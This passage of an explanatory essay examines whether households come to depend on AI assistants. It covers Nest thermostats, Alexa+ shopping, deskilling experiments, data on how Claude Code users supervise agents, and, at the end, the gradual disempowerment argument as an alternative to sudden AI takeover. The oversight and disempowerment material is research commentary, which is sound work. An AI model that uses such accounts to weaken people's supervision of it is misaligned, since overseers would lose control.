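A higher level of use would fit all three views, so researchers would have to find out what happens after the rise. A simple model shows what to look for. Let *n* be the number of tasks a household delegates. Each month it adds *a* new ones for ordinary reasons, such as a new device or a friend's suggestion. Each existing delegation also leads to *g* further ones a month, as the loop predicts, and the household drops a share *d* of what it has. Then

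monthly change in *n* = *a* + *gn* − *dn*

If *g* is smaller than *d*, the household eventually settles at *a* / (*d* − *g*) tasks. If *g* is larger, the household keeps adding tasks until none are left to hand over. The table uses invented values of *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 5%, and each household starts at zero tasks.

| Further delegations per existing one, each month (*g*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
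|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 25 |
| 0.06 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 40.8 | Grows until tasks run out |

After a year, the household heading for total delegation has handed over fewer than two more tasks than the household with no loop, but after five years it has handed over four times as many. The log studies covered each household for about a year or less on average, so they could easily have missed a slow build-up. Most people have had Alexa+ for less than a year, which is too short to show that the plateau has gone.

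A better assistant could also raise use without any loop. In the model, with *g* at zero, halving the share of tasks that people drop each month, from 5% to 2.5%, doubles the plateau from 10 tasks to 20. People could drop fewer tasks simply because the assistant makes fewer mistakes. To find evidence for the loop, researchers would have to show that handing over one task makes a household more likely to hand over another.

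Amazon or Google could collect most of the data needed to tell whether households delegate more over time. For each household, the company would count every active delegation, including silent ones such as schedules and repeat orders, and record when it started and when someone cancelled it. It would group households by start date so that newcomers did not hide changes among long-standing users. Microsoft researchers grouped users this way in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of people's conversations with language models over time. The company would also have to keep households that quit in the count, at zero if they had cancelled everything.

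The automatic upgrades may have created a useful experiment. If Amazon upgraded Prime members in batches, and chose the batches without regard to how much people used Alexa, those it upgraded first should closely resemble those it upgraded later. Comparing the two groups after the first upgrade but before the second would show how the new assistant affected household delegation, without the results being skewed by the enthusiasm of people who had asked for it. Only Amazon knows whether the order was arbitrary enough for this to work.

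To measure *g*, a company could randomly offer some households help with setting up one useful routine, such as a heating schedule, and then see whether they went on to delegate unrelated tasks more often than the others. If the households that got help delegated nothing else over the next two years, that would count against the claim that delegation spreads. If they handed over the shopping too, researchers would still have to visit some of the homes to find out how it had been done before, because a family that replaces a supermarket's repeat order with Alexa's has delegated nothing new.

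## Whether people keep track of what they handed over and keep the skill

A household that remembers what it has delegated, and can still do the job itself, can end the arrangement whenever it stops being worthwhile. Some households keep the skill but lose track of the task. A family that could easily turn down the heating, for example, might never notice that the heating runs all day in an empty house. People who check everything can still lose the skill, because reading a shopping list takes less thought than writing one.

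### Living with a thermostat that sets itself

Some of the most detailed evidence on attention comes from the Nest thermostat's first year. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households in 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat learned a schedule, and its Auto-Away feature saved energy when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

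Many thermostat owners paid close attention at first. One man constantly adjusted the temperature in the first week because it was fun, found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map", and erased it. Another saw in the log that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. But once most participants had settled into a schedule, they paid less attention to it and to the log.

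Some Nest owners missed failures as a result. One woman discovered two months after installing hers that Auto-Away had not worked for several days during the hottest week. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away didn't switch on while they were out. An ordinary household would probably notice less than these people did, since they were recording what their thermostat did for researchers and most had owned it for only a few weeks. Eighteen of the 19 main users were also men, and many worked in software.

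The same households also intervened often. One man turned the temperature down when his pregnant daughter visited, and the Nest added the change to its schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said, and he was considering taking it off the wall. Another man switched Auto-Away off after his home reached about 80°F while he was working there. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out, but he left the feature off because he no longer trusted it.

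People acted quickly when they were too hot or too cold, but missed failures that happened when nobody was there to feel them. This fits the earlier point that households correct the mistakes they notice. It also means that whether people notice a failure depends on the kind of failure as well as on the person.

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied thermostat use on a much larger scale in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. They gave smart thermostats to a random subset of 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for one, and followed all the households' energy use for 18 months. Engineering estimates predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. Households with the thermostat used 0.09% less electricity and 1.70% more gas, and neither difference was statistically significant. Every version of the analysis ruled out the predicted gas saving, but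 only one ruled out the predicted electricity saving, so the gas result is firmer.

Brandon and colleagues conclude from the thermostats' records that people cancelled the savings by overriding their schedules. Almost every household programmed a schedule, at least half of them on the day of installation, and typical settings were close to what the US Department of Energy recommends. People then overrode those settings an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households that kept to efficient schedules used 8% to 19% less gas than the control group, but they may have been more frugal to begin with.

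People who override a thermostat nearly twice a day remember that it is there, but an override usually changes the temperature for one evening and leaves the schedule alone. Someone who turns up the heat at seven every night for a year is paying attention to their comfort but ignoring the schedule they have left the thermostat to run, which they could correct permanently. Some overrides were part of a sensible plan, though. A few households set the heating so low in the morning that it was effectively off, then turned it up whenever they got home.

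Overriding doesn't always eliminate the savings. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a Nest pilot that ran in Pasco, Washington, from 2013 to 2015. Participants also changed their settings, some up and some down, yet the average home saved a significant amount of energy. The savings varied widely between homes.

### Foreseeing dependence without examining it

Many people worry about depending on a smart home before they have one. For *Benefits and risks of smart home technologies* (2017), Wilson, Hargreaves and Hauxwell-Baldwin surveyed 1,025 UK homeowners in autumn 2015. They found that 77% agreed such devices risked making domestic life more dependent on technology, and 63% agreed they risked making it more dependent on electricity networks. These worries were more common than worries about privacy. Citizens Advice's *Current consumer attitudes to smart home technology* similarly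 found that most consumers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, even though they might own some of the devices.

This counts against at least the strongest form of the idea that people become dependent without realising it. But only about 4% of the homeowners in Wilson and colleagues' survey already had smart-home devices, so nearly all of them were judging a home they didn't live in. People can also foresee dependence in general while it grows unexamined in their own home. Joel could take a few seconds to agree strongly with a general statement about dependence and still not realise that his father's only bedside lamp runs through the same account as the heating.

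A good time to examine dependence on automation would be just before installation. Wilson and colleagues also surveyed 45 people from 18 households that were about to receive smart heating controls and other devices in a trial. The researchers left out the questions about risk to avoid worrying the participants. That is understandable in a trial that relied on volunteers, but it meant they didn't ask about dependence among the people with the most immediate reason to think about it.

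Sellers don't encourage such a review either. Wilson and colleagues analysed marketing material from 62 companies and found that it promoted devices that let customers "set and forget" their preferences. It also stressed that people could override the settings at any time. A customer could reasonably conclude that they needn't think about the arrangement until something went wrong.

### Who in the home does the checking

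In many homes, one person installs the devices and chooses the settings, and everyone else lives with the result. Researchers call the first person the pilot user and the others passenger users. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children. Fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Children had the least control, though they negotiated and resisted.

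Ten of the fathers had put the air conditioning in a child's bedroom on a schedule. In one family, the daughter fell asleep at a different time each night, so the father's automation gave her mother a new nightly task of starting the shut-off timer by hand once the girl was asleep. The mother often forgot, and the next morning the father would find the air conditioner still running and send her a reminder.

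Passenger users can also stop an automation without anyone realising. One girl's grandmother preferred physical switches and turned the air conditioner off by hand when she visited. Sometimes the family didn't realise that the schedule had not turned it back on until the room got hot.

In these families, one person understood the system and another understood the people. The father knew what the app would do, and the mother knew when the child fell asleep. A household would need both of them to apply the removal test properly, and Marta and Joel's would also need Henrik.

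People who work in a home may have even less say. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, who had little or no control over the cameras and speakers in their employers' homes. Some complained that a contract might mention only "CCTV" when the cameras could also detect sounds such as crying. One worker found her predecessor's data on a smart speaker and wondered whether her own would stay there after she left. The study included only workers, not employers, and some of them valued cameras as evidence in a dispute. Still, if only the owners reviewed the devices in such a home, they could easily overlook how those devices affected the people working there.

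The workers generally had more control in their own homes, but a man managed the devices in many of these homes. One participant's father had the only account that could delete or share the camera's recordings.

*Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) argues that automation can concentrate power in whoever manages the system, which may be a relative, a landlord or a company. But it also cites a 2023 study by Aagaard, which found that in many homes everyone who wanted control had it. This is good evidence against assuming that in every home the system's manager holds the power and everyone else is helpless. It is weaker evidence that everyone has examined the arrangement, since people are unlikely to want control over a setting they don't know about.

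Automation can also give more control to someone who avoided using the older device. A woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. With the Nest, she checked and changed the temperature from her phone. In another home, a man programmed the schedule himself because he considered his family's adjustments wasteful and didn't want the Nest to learn from them.

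### Taking the first suggestion

People can also stop paying attention to the choices a machine offers them. In August 2026, Amazon said that people using Alexa+ on Fire TV, its television system, were choosing the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more than they had with the original Alexa. This might mean viewers were getting used to letting the machine choose.

Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, points out that Amazon gave no starting rate, time period or method for the 40% figure. It would fit a rise from 10% of searches to 14%, with most viewers still rejecting the top suggestion, or a rise from 50% to 70%, with most accepting it.

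Amazon's wording also leaves unclear whether the number of top picks rose or their share of all searches. It said that customers have nearly twice as many conversations on Fire TV as before. Suppose a viewer used to search 100 times and take the top suggestion 30 times. If searches doubled and top picks rose by 40%, the viewer would take the top suggestion 42 times out of 200, and the share would fall from 30% to 21%. Rijo assumes that the share rose, which is the more natural reading, but Amazon would need to publish the underlying numbers to confirm it.

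Even if the share did rise, the recommendations may simply have improved, as Amazon says they have. Someone who asks for a thriller with a female lead and gets a good one has little reason to keep looking. Amazon could test whether viewers take the first suggestion because it is better or because they aren't paying attention by occasionally swapping the first two at random. If viewers took whatever came first even when the better film was second, they would have largely handed the choice over.

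Whether viewers compare Alexa+'s suggestions or take the first one matters because Amazon makes money from some of them. According to Amazon's *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026), advertisers can pay to have films and shows appear when people ask Alexa+ for something to watch on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. Viewers who compare the options can more easily ignore a poor sponsored suggestion.

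### Why supervising a machine doesn't keep people in practice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervising a machine does little to preserve the skill needed to do its work. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. They also lose skills they don't use, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

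She also noticed that the operators of her day had learned to do their jobs by hand before automation arrived, and she doubted that later generations would have those skills. The same worry applies to Marta and Joel's daughter.

Her argument applies most strongly when someone must suddenly take over a hard task, as in a cockpit. Few household tasks are both hard and urgent. Heating can fail suddenly, but adjusting a thermostat by hand is easy. Managing a family budget is harder, but it rarely has to be done immediately. A family that has forgotten how to plan meals can eat simple ones for a week while it relearns. However, plants and airlines can train their staff for failures, while families get no training in how to manage without an automated grocery order.

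Researchers have studied what happens to some everyday skills, including navigation, after people hand them to a machine. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more since the first test tended to decline more steeply. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a paper that models dependence on AI mathematically, gives the correlation as −0.68. This is a strong correlation, but with only 13 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

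People whose memory was already getting worse might also have turned to GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot doubted this, because heavy users had not reported a worse sense of direction. But people are imperfect judges of their own sense of direction, and only an experiment could settle the question.

### What people could do after the AI was gone

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill someone already had. Most recent experiments instead test whether people learn less when AI helps them practise.

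In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems and could skip any of them without penalty. Some had an AI assistant that could give them the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order. For part of the session, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position for a small deduction from their score.

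| Experiment | People compared | Result without AI | AI available earlier | No AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 | Problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| | | Problems skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 | Problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| | | Problems skipped | 10% | 7% |
| Wu and colleagues, cheapest help | 85 | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.32 | 1.95 |

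The gap in problems solved between the groups with and without AI was 0.45 standard deviations in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, but only 0.20 in the second. The first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them remained in the AI group. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, so its smaller gap is more trustworthy. The difference in how often its two groups skipped problems could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found the same general pattern.

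How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning.

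Wu and colleagues' result is weaker. The difference in the table was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and people in every condition placed about the same number of objects correctly once the AI was gone. But people who had been able to get cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help. How long people worked on their own before asking for help predicted their improvement, but the number of requests did not once the researchers accounted for that time.

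Wu and colleagues also describe a programming study by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI help weakened people's understanding of code, although those who stayed mentally engaged still learned. *The enrichment paradox* describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had practised maths with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided at least part of the harm.

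These experiments are reasonable evidence that copying answers is a poor way to learn, but weaker evidence that people lose skills they already have. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the people without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves, so they may have done better only because they had practised more. Participants also had little reason to persist, since wrong answers had no consequences. A parent who has to work out whether the family can pay its gas bill has a much better reason to keep trying.

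The best-known evidence that experts lose an existing skill comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. They also noted that other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, did not fall significantly. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations.

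*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence for deskilling "nascent" and says that researchers still don't agree on how to measure it. It proposes a measure that can also show gains in skill, since working with an algorithm might teach people to decide better without it.

### Which household skills could fade

None of these studies tested cooking, budgeting or meal planning, so any claim about those skills is an extrapolation. *The enrichment paradox* estimates that people lose between 0.2% and 4.7% of a skill each month, depending on the field. The household in the earlier toy model got stuck within four months, but at an invented loss rate of 10% a month. At the paper's estimated rates, it would take between eight months and 15 years to get stuck.

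These estimates are rough. For navigation, the paper treats the correlation of −0.68 as consistent with a 30% loss of ability over three years, but a correlation measures how closely GPS use and decline went together, not how large the decline was.

How well someone learned a skill probably matters more than any average rate of forgetting. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) explains that people keep a skill better if they continued to practise it well after first mastering it. Someone who has cooked most nights for 20 years can probably still make soup after a year of takeaways, but someone who learned to keep a budget last spring and handed it to an app in the summer may have to start again.

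An assistant may also take over only part of a task. If it suggests the lentil soup, Marta still chops the onions and notices when the pan is too hot, so she stays in practice at cooking but loses practice at deciding what to cook. She would lose practice at both if the family had finished meals delivered. Lighting and vacuuming involve hardly any skill to lose.

Shopping and budgeting also depend on information that goes out of date. Even with a perfect memory, Marta could be wrong about the price of rice, because she would remember what it cost four years ago. This is easier to fix than a lost skill, since a couple of trips to the supermarket would bring her up to date. Judging whether the family can afford a bigger flat is harder to relearn, because she has to combine many such facts and may not see the results for years.

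People may not notice that they are getting worse at household tasks such as meal planning, which nobody assesses. By contrast, *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as easy to detect in medical training, because trainees take assessments that show when their performance drops.

Marta could test herself by pausing the grocery order for six weeks. If the first shop went badly and the third went well, the family would have lost little that mattered. Researchers tested people only briefly after removing the AI, so the experiments can't show how quickly people recover a skill. Researchers could run Marta's trial with many families and compare them with neighbours who had always done their own shopping.

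## Whether reliance on small tasks leads to reliance on large ones

If Marta and Joel hand over only lights, heating and groceries, their dependence will probably stay modest, apart from Henrik's lamp. The delegation loop is much more worrying if trusting a machine with the hall light makes a family more willing to let one choose its mortgage.

The claim is that a household that has handed over small tasks is more likely to hand over a large one because of that experience. A large task here means one where a single mistake costs a lot or is hard to undo, such as choosing a school or deciding whether to leave a job. Most purchases don't qualify, since a family can return a kettle. As with the removal test, the right comparison is with the same household:

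spillover = chance of delegating the large task after delegating small ones − chance if the household had never delegated the small ones

Without the subtraction, the claim would look true even if it were false. People who enjoy gadgets automate their lights and also try shopping agents, but automating the lights needn't have led them to try the agents. The claim is also harder to support for a household than for one person, because Joel's good experience with the heating schedule may not increase Marta's trust in a machine that plans the family budget.

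### Commitment, trust and stored card details

Reliance on AI for small tasks could lead to reliance on it for large ones through commitment, because people who agree to something minor may find it harder to refuse something bigger. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, called this the foot-in-the-door technique. They phoned women in California and asked a few questions about their soap and other household products. A few days later, they asked to send five or six men into each woman's home for two hours to catalogue everything in her cupboards. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not been called before.

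In a second experiment, residents who had agreed to put up a small sign about safe driving were much more likely to accept a huge, ugly one in their front garden two weeks later. Even people who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful agreed more often (about 47%) than people who hadn't been approached before (17%). Freedman and Fraser suggested that the first request had changed how people saw themselves. By the same reasoning, Joel might come to think of himself as someone who lets machines run the house.

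Later research found a weaker effect. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) combined the results of more than 120 experimental groups and found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or a reverse effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the technique works better for good causes than for commercial requests, and better when people get nothing in return for the first favour. A company selling convenience makes a commercial request and gives people something in return. Joel automated the heating to save himself trouble, so he does not need to explain the choice by deciding that he is the kind of person who automates things.

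Trust could also spread from one task to another. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggests that someone who finds an AI system useful for factual questions may come to expect equally certain answers to personal ones. This is more plausible for a general assistant than for older machines, because the assistant that turns off Marta's kitchen light will also answer a question about her job, while a washing machine only washes clothes. If trust spreads like this, distrust should too, so a family whose assistant keeps misunderstanding "lights off" should be less willing to let it do their shopping.

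Finally, a household might delegate more without trusting the machine more, because the account already holds its address, card and preferences. Suppose entering these details takes 20 minutes and handing over a one-off purchase saves 15. A family wouldn't enter them for that purchase alone, but if it had already stored them for the grocery order, it would save the full 15 minutes. Moz Thomas of Amazon told Modern Retail about asking Alexa+ for ideas for a son's birthday present and settling on an electric guitar. Thomas then told the assistant, in one more sentence, to buy the guitar if the price fell far enough.

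### What Amazon's sales figures can show

Amazon's figures are the best commercial evidence that people who use an assistant go on to buy more through it. Purchases rose threefold from the old Alexa to Alexa+, and 400 million people used Alexa for Shopping in a year. Constantin also reports that interactions with the shopping assistant grew 570% in a year and that its US users spend 50% more per order than other customers.

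The threefold rise is a difference between two products, but the spillover claim is about how a household changes as it gains experience with one. If Alexa+ handles "order the usual coffee" correctly and the old Alexa often didn't, purchases would rise even among people who had never automated anything. Some of these purchases may also have moved from the phone to the speaker. If a family used to buy dishwasher tablets in Amazon's app and now buys them by voice, the only task it has delegated is typing the order.

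Most of the 400 million are not smart-home households that moved on to bigger tasks. As Axios reported, people can use Alexa for Shopping without an Echo or a Prime membership, and it replaced an earlier assistant, Rufus, which had over 300 million users in 2025. Alexa for Shopping had used its new name for only about five months when Amazon published the 12-month figure, so the total presumably includes Rufus users. Amazon also put the assistant in its main search bar, where shoppers can use it without having decided to try an AI assistant.

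The larger orders could come entirely from differences between customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some customers spend $90 per order because they have big families, and others spend $50. If the assistant appeals more to the big families, its users will place larger orders on average, even if it changes nobody's spending.

| | Share who spend $90 | Share who spend $50 | Average order |
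|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the assistant | 70% | 30% | $78 |
| People who don't | 5% | 95% | $52 |

The users' average order is 50% larger, even though the assistant has had no effect. Amazon could rule this out by comparing how customers' orders changed after they started using the assistant with how orders changed over the same period among similar customers who hadn't started yet.

Jassy's remark that few customers yet shop through other companies' agents is evidence against this. As Amazon's chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, and Constantin notes that Meta calls shopping the top use of Muse, the agent Amazon blocked. But that only ranks shopping against Muse's other uses, and Stripe's $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend suggests Jassy is right that shopping through agents is still small in scale.

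Many households had trusted a voice assistant with lights and timers for years before shopping agents appeared. If that trust carried over easily to AI in general, one might expect more of them to shop through agents by now. This is only weak evidence against spillover, because even trusting customers would be slow to adopt an agent that works badly or that the biggest shop has blocked. The contrast with Amazon's own assistant fits the idea that stored details matter more than trust, since Amazon already has the customer's card and address.

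### How supervision changes with experience

The most detailed evidence on how people's delegation changes with experience comes from programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a user's instructions. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

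| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | around 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with about 750. The newer users in the interruption figures had around 10 sessions.

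People who give the agent more freedom also stop it more often, and Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in once it has started going wrong. Similarly, Marta could approve each item as an assistant adds it to the basket, or she could watch the basket fill and stop the assistant at the third salty dinner. She would interrupt more often the second way, but she would not necessarily have less control.

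Approving every step may also be less useful than it seems. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most manual approval in Claude Code with an automated check by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They had been clicking through the small decisions and scrutinising the larger ones. This is encouraging for household automation because it suggests that carelessness about small decisions needn't spread to large ones.

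The interruptions also have less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which go wrong more often. When Claude classified the reasons for interrupting, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, the figures can't show how closely they were watching the other 91%.

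The experienced users may also have wanted more automation from the start. The data covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. To separate the effect of experience from that of enthusiasm, Anthropic would have to compare the same people's behavior at their 10th and 750th sessions.

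*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found that people still object to an agent's work after delegating to it. Users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. They pushed back about as often when they relied on the agent to write all the code.

### Whether bigger tasks get less oversight

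Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on the most complex. People who worry about growing dependence would expect this difference, but the data compare different tasks and don't follow the same people over time. Part of the difference arises because nobody can approve each of several thousand steps. Both figures may also be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

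Large delegations also grew more than ordinary ones. The typical Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases and suggests that heavy users' increasing trust was one cause. But the number of users was also growing quickly, and a few newcomers with very ambitious projects could produce the same trend.

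People can hand more work to AI without knowing less about it. In separate research on coding sessions from a seven-month period, Anthropic found that the more expertise people had in the subject of their work, the more the agent did per instruction. Experts can describe a large job precisely and recognise a bad result. In a home, the person best able to delegate the family budget would be someone who could also manage it alone.

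All of this is about coding, which differs from housework. Programmers can run a program to see if it works, and they are usually at the keyboard while the agent is busy. Marta and Joel's grocery order goes through on a Thursday when nobody is looking, and no test will reveal that it costs $12 too much. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work takes real effort. That may be true of professionals who are responsible for the result, but a family could trust the agent sooner, because it can't check the work and so never sees a mistake.

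### Young adults who say they depend on chatbots

Examples of people delegating large tasks are easier to find among chatbot users. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

Those 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day, and the others several times a week. The 74 were also more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. Session length made no significant difference. Feeling dependent therefore seems to be linked more to a habit of asking the chatbot every small question than to long conversations. That fits the delegation loop, although people who feel dependent for some other reason would also use the chatbot more often.

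Participants described delegating decisions of very different sizes. One used a chatbot to work out where to eat, and another mentioned "work, health, and life decisions". A third knew someone who had let a chatbot plan their children's days, including wake-up times and bedtimes. These accounts come from three different participants, each surveyed only once, so it is unknown whether the person who now asks about health and work began by asking about restaurants.

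Existing AI dependence questionnaires did not identify these people. Even the 74 mostly disagreed, for example, that they could not bear to lose access. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't match what young people mean by dependence. Many of the statements are about distress, and someone can lose a skill without being distressed. The removal test would work better here because it would check whether people could still make the decisions without the chatbot, however they felt about losing it.

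### Asking a machine what to do

Cheng and colleagues took subjective personal questions that people had typed to a model and sorted them by whether the user wanted the model to settle the matter or to help them think. For example, a user who types "What should my fitness goals be?" is asking for a decision, while one who types "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is asking for options. They call requests for a decision "oracle use".

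Researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and who donated an analysis of their chat histories, covering 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model classified the messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them. Over those years, the share of oracle requests rose steadily, and requests for a decision rose while requests for options fell. In about 60,000 public ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 2024, requests to interpret or judge a situation also became more common relative to other personal questions.

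This is the best evidence so far that people hand over more judgement as time passes, but it doesn't show them moving from small decisions to large ones. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" and a question about quitting a job both count as oracle use, so a person whose share of such requests doubled might just be asking for more evening plans. Models also improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and people who had given up on chatbots would not have qualified for the study.

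Most participants also misjudged what they delegated. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. Random guessing among the eight options would have got six or seven right. Their combined estimates placed asking for decisions fourth, although it was the most common use in the data. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right. This is close to unexamined dependence, but the study measured only what people asked for and did not test whether they could have decided without help.

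Two experiments suggest possible causes. In the first, 520 people each talked to a language model about a real dilemma in work or relationships, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI asked it to settle the matter in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others. Some of the gap may come from the way the model wrote when imitating a person.

The second used data from a three-week study of 1,015 people whose chatbot either flattered them, challenged them or did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is small, but because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, it shows that a company can change how much judgement people hand over by changing how its model talks. Large delegations could therefore grow without small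 ones leading to them.

There is much less evidence that trust spreads from one kind of task to another. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who use AI more often also make more oracle requests, and that these requests grow alongside overall use. Both facts fit their suggestion, but they would also be true if some people simply like asking machines for things. Researchers could use the chat histories for a better test, sorting each person's requests by how much was at stake and checking whether a run of trivial ones tends to come before the first serious one.

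### The missing study

None of this research follows households from delegating small tasks to delegating large ones and compares them with households that never delegated the small ones. A researcher could start with families that have no home automation and randomly give some of them lights and timers that work well. Others would get an older, less reliable system, and the rest would get nothing for a year. Then every family would be offered the same agent, which reviews the family's insurance and energy contracts and can switch them without asking. For some, the offer would come from the company that runs their lights, with their details already filled in.

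The table gives invented acceptance rates, assuming that 10% of families without automation would say yes and that only one of the three explanations is true.

| What the family had | Who offers the agent | Commitment | Trust that spreads | Stored details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | Another company | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reliable lights | Another company | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Unreliable lights | Another company | 15% | 7% | 10% |
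| Reliable lights | Same company | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If commitment drives delegation, families who agreed to automated lights should hand over more tasks even when the lights work badly. If trust drives it, unreliable lights should make them less willing to do so. If only the stored details matter, families with the lights should be no keener than other people on an agent from an outside company, which wouldn't have those details. More than one explanation could be partly true, and families might trust only the company whose lights worked well.

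To detect a difference between 10% and 15% reliably, the study would need nearly 700 families in each of the four groups, or about 2,700 in total. A study of that size, roughly twice that of the Californian thermostat trial, is large but feasible. The researchers should record who in each home accepted the offer, since it may not be the person who had got used to the lights. They should also return after two years to see whether anyone reads the contracts the agent chose, and whether the family could still choose one without it.

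## Whether the household pattern foreshadows gradual disempowerment

If Marta and Joel let an agent choose their mortgage because another agent had managed their lights well, only they would lose control, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes power. They asked what would happen if AI kept getting better at useful work, and companies, governments and individuals kept adopting it for sensible reasons.

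"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't discuss thermostats or repeat orders, so any comparison with a home is an inference. The comparison is useful only where a step in the paper's argument has a counterpart in a household.

### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not completely, for two reasons. First, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need people. Factories need workers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. A government that depends on skilled workers and their taxes has a reason to pay for schools, whether or not it cares about children. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people protects us more than our deliberate choices do, and that we overlook it because every society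 has had it.

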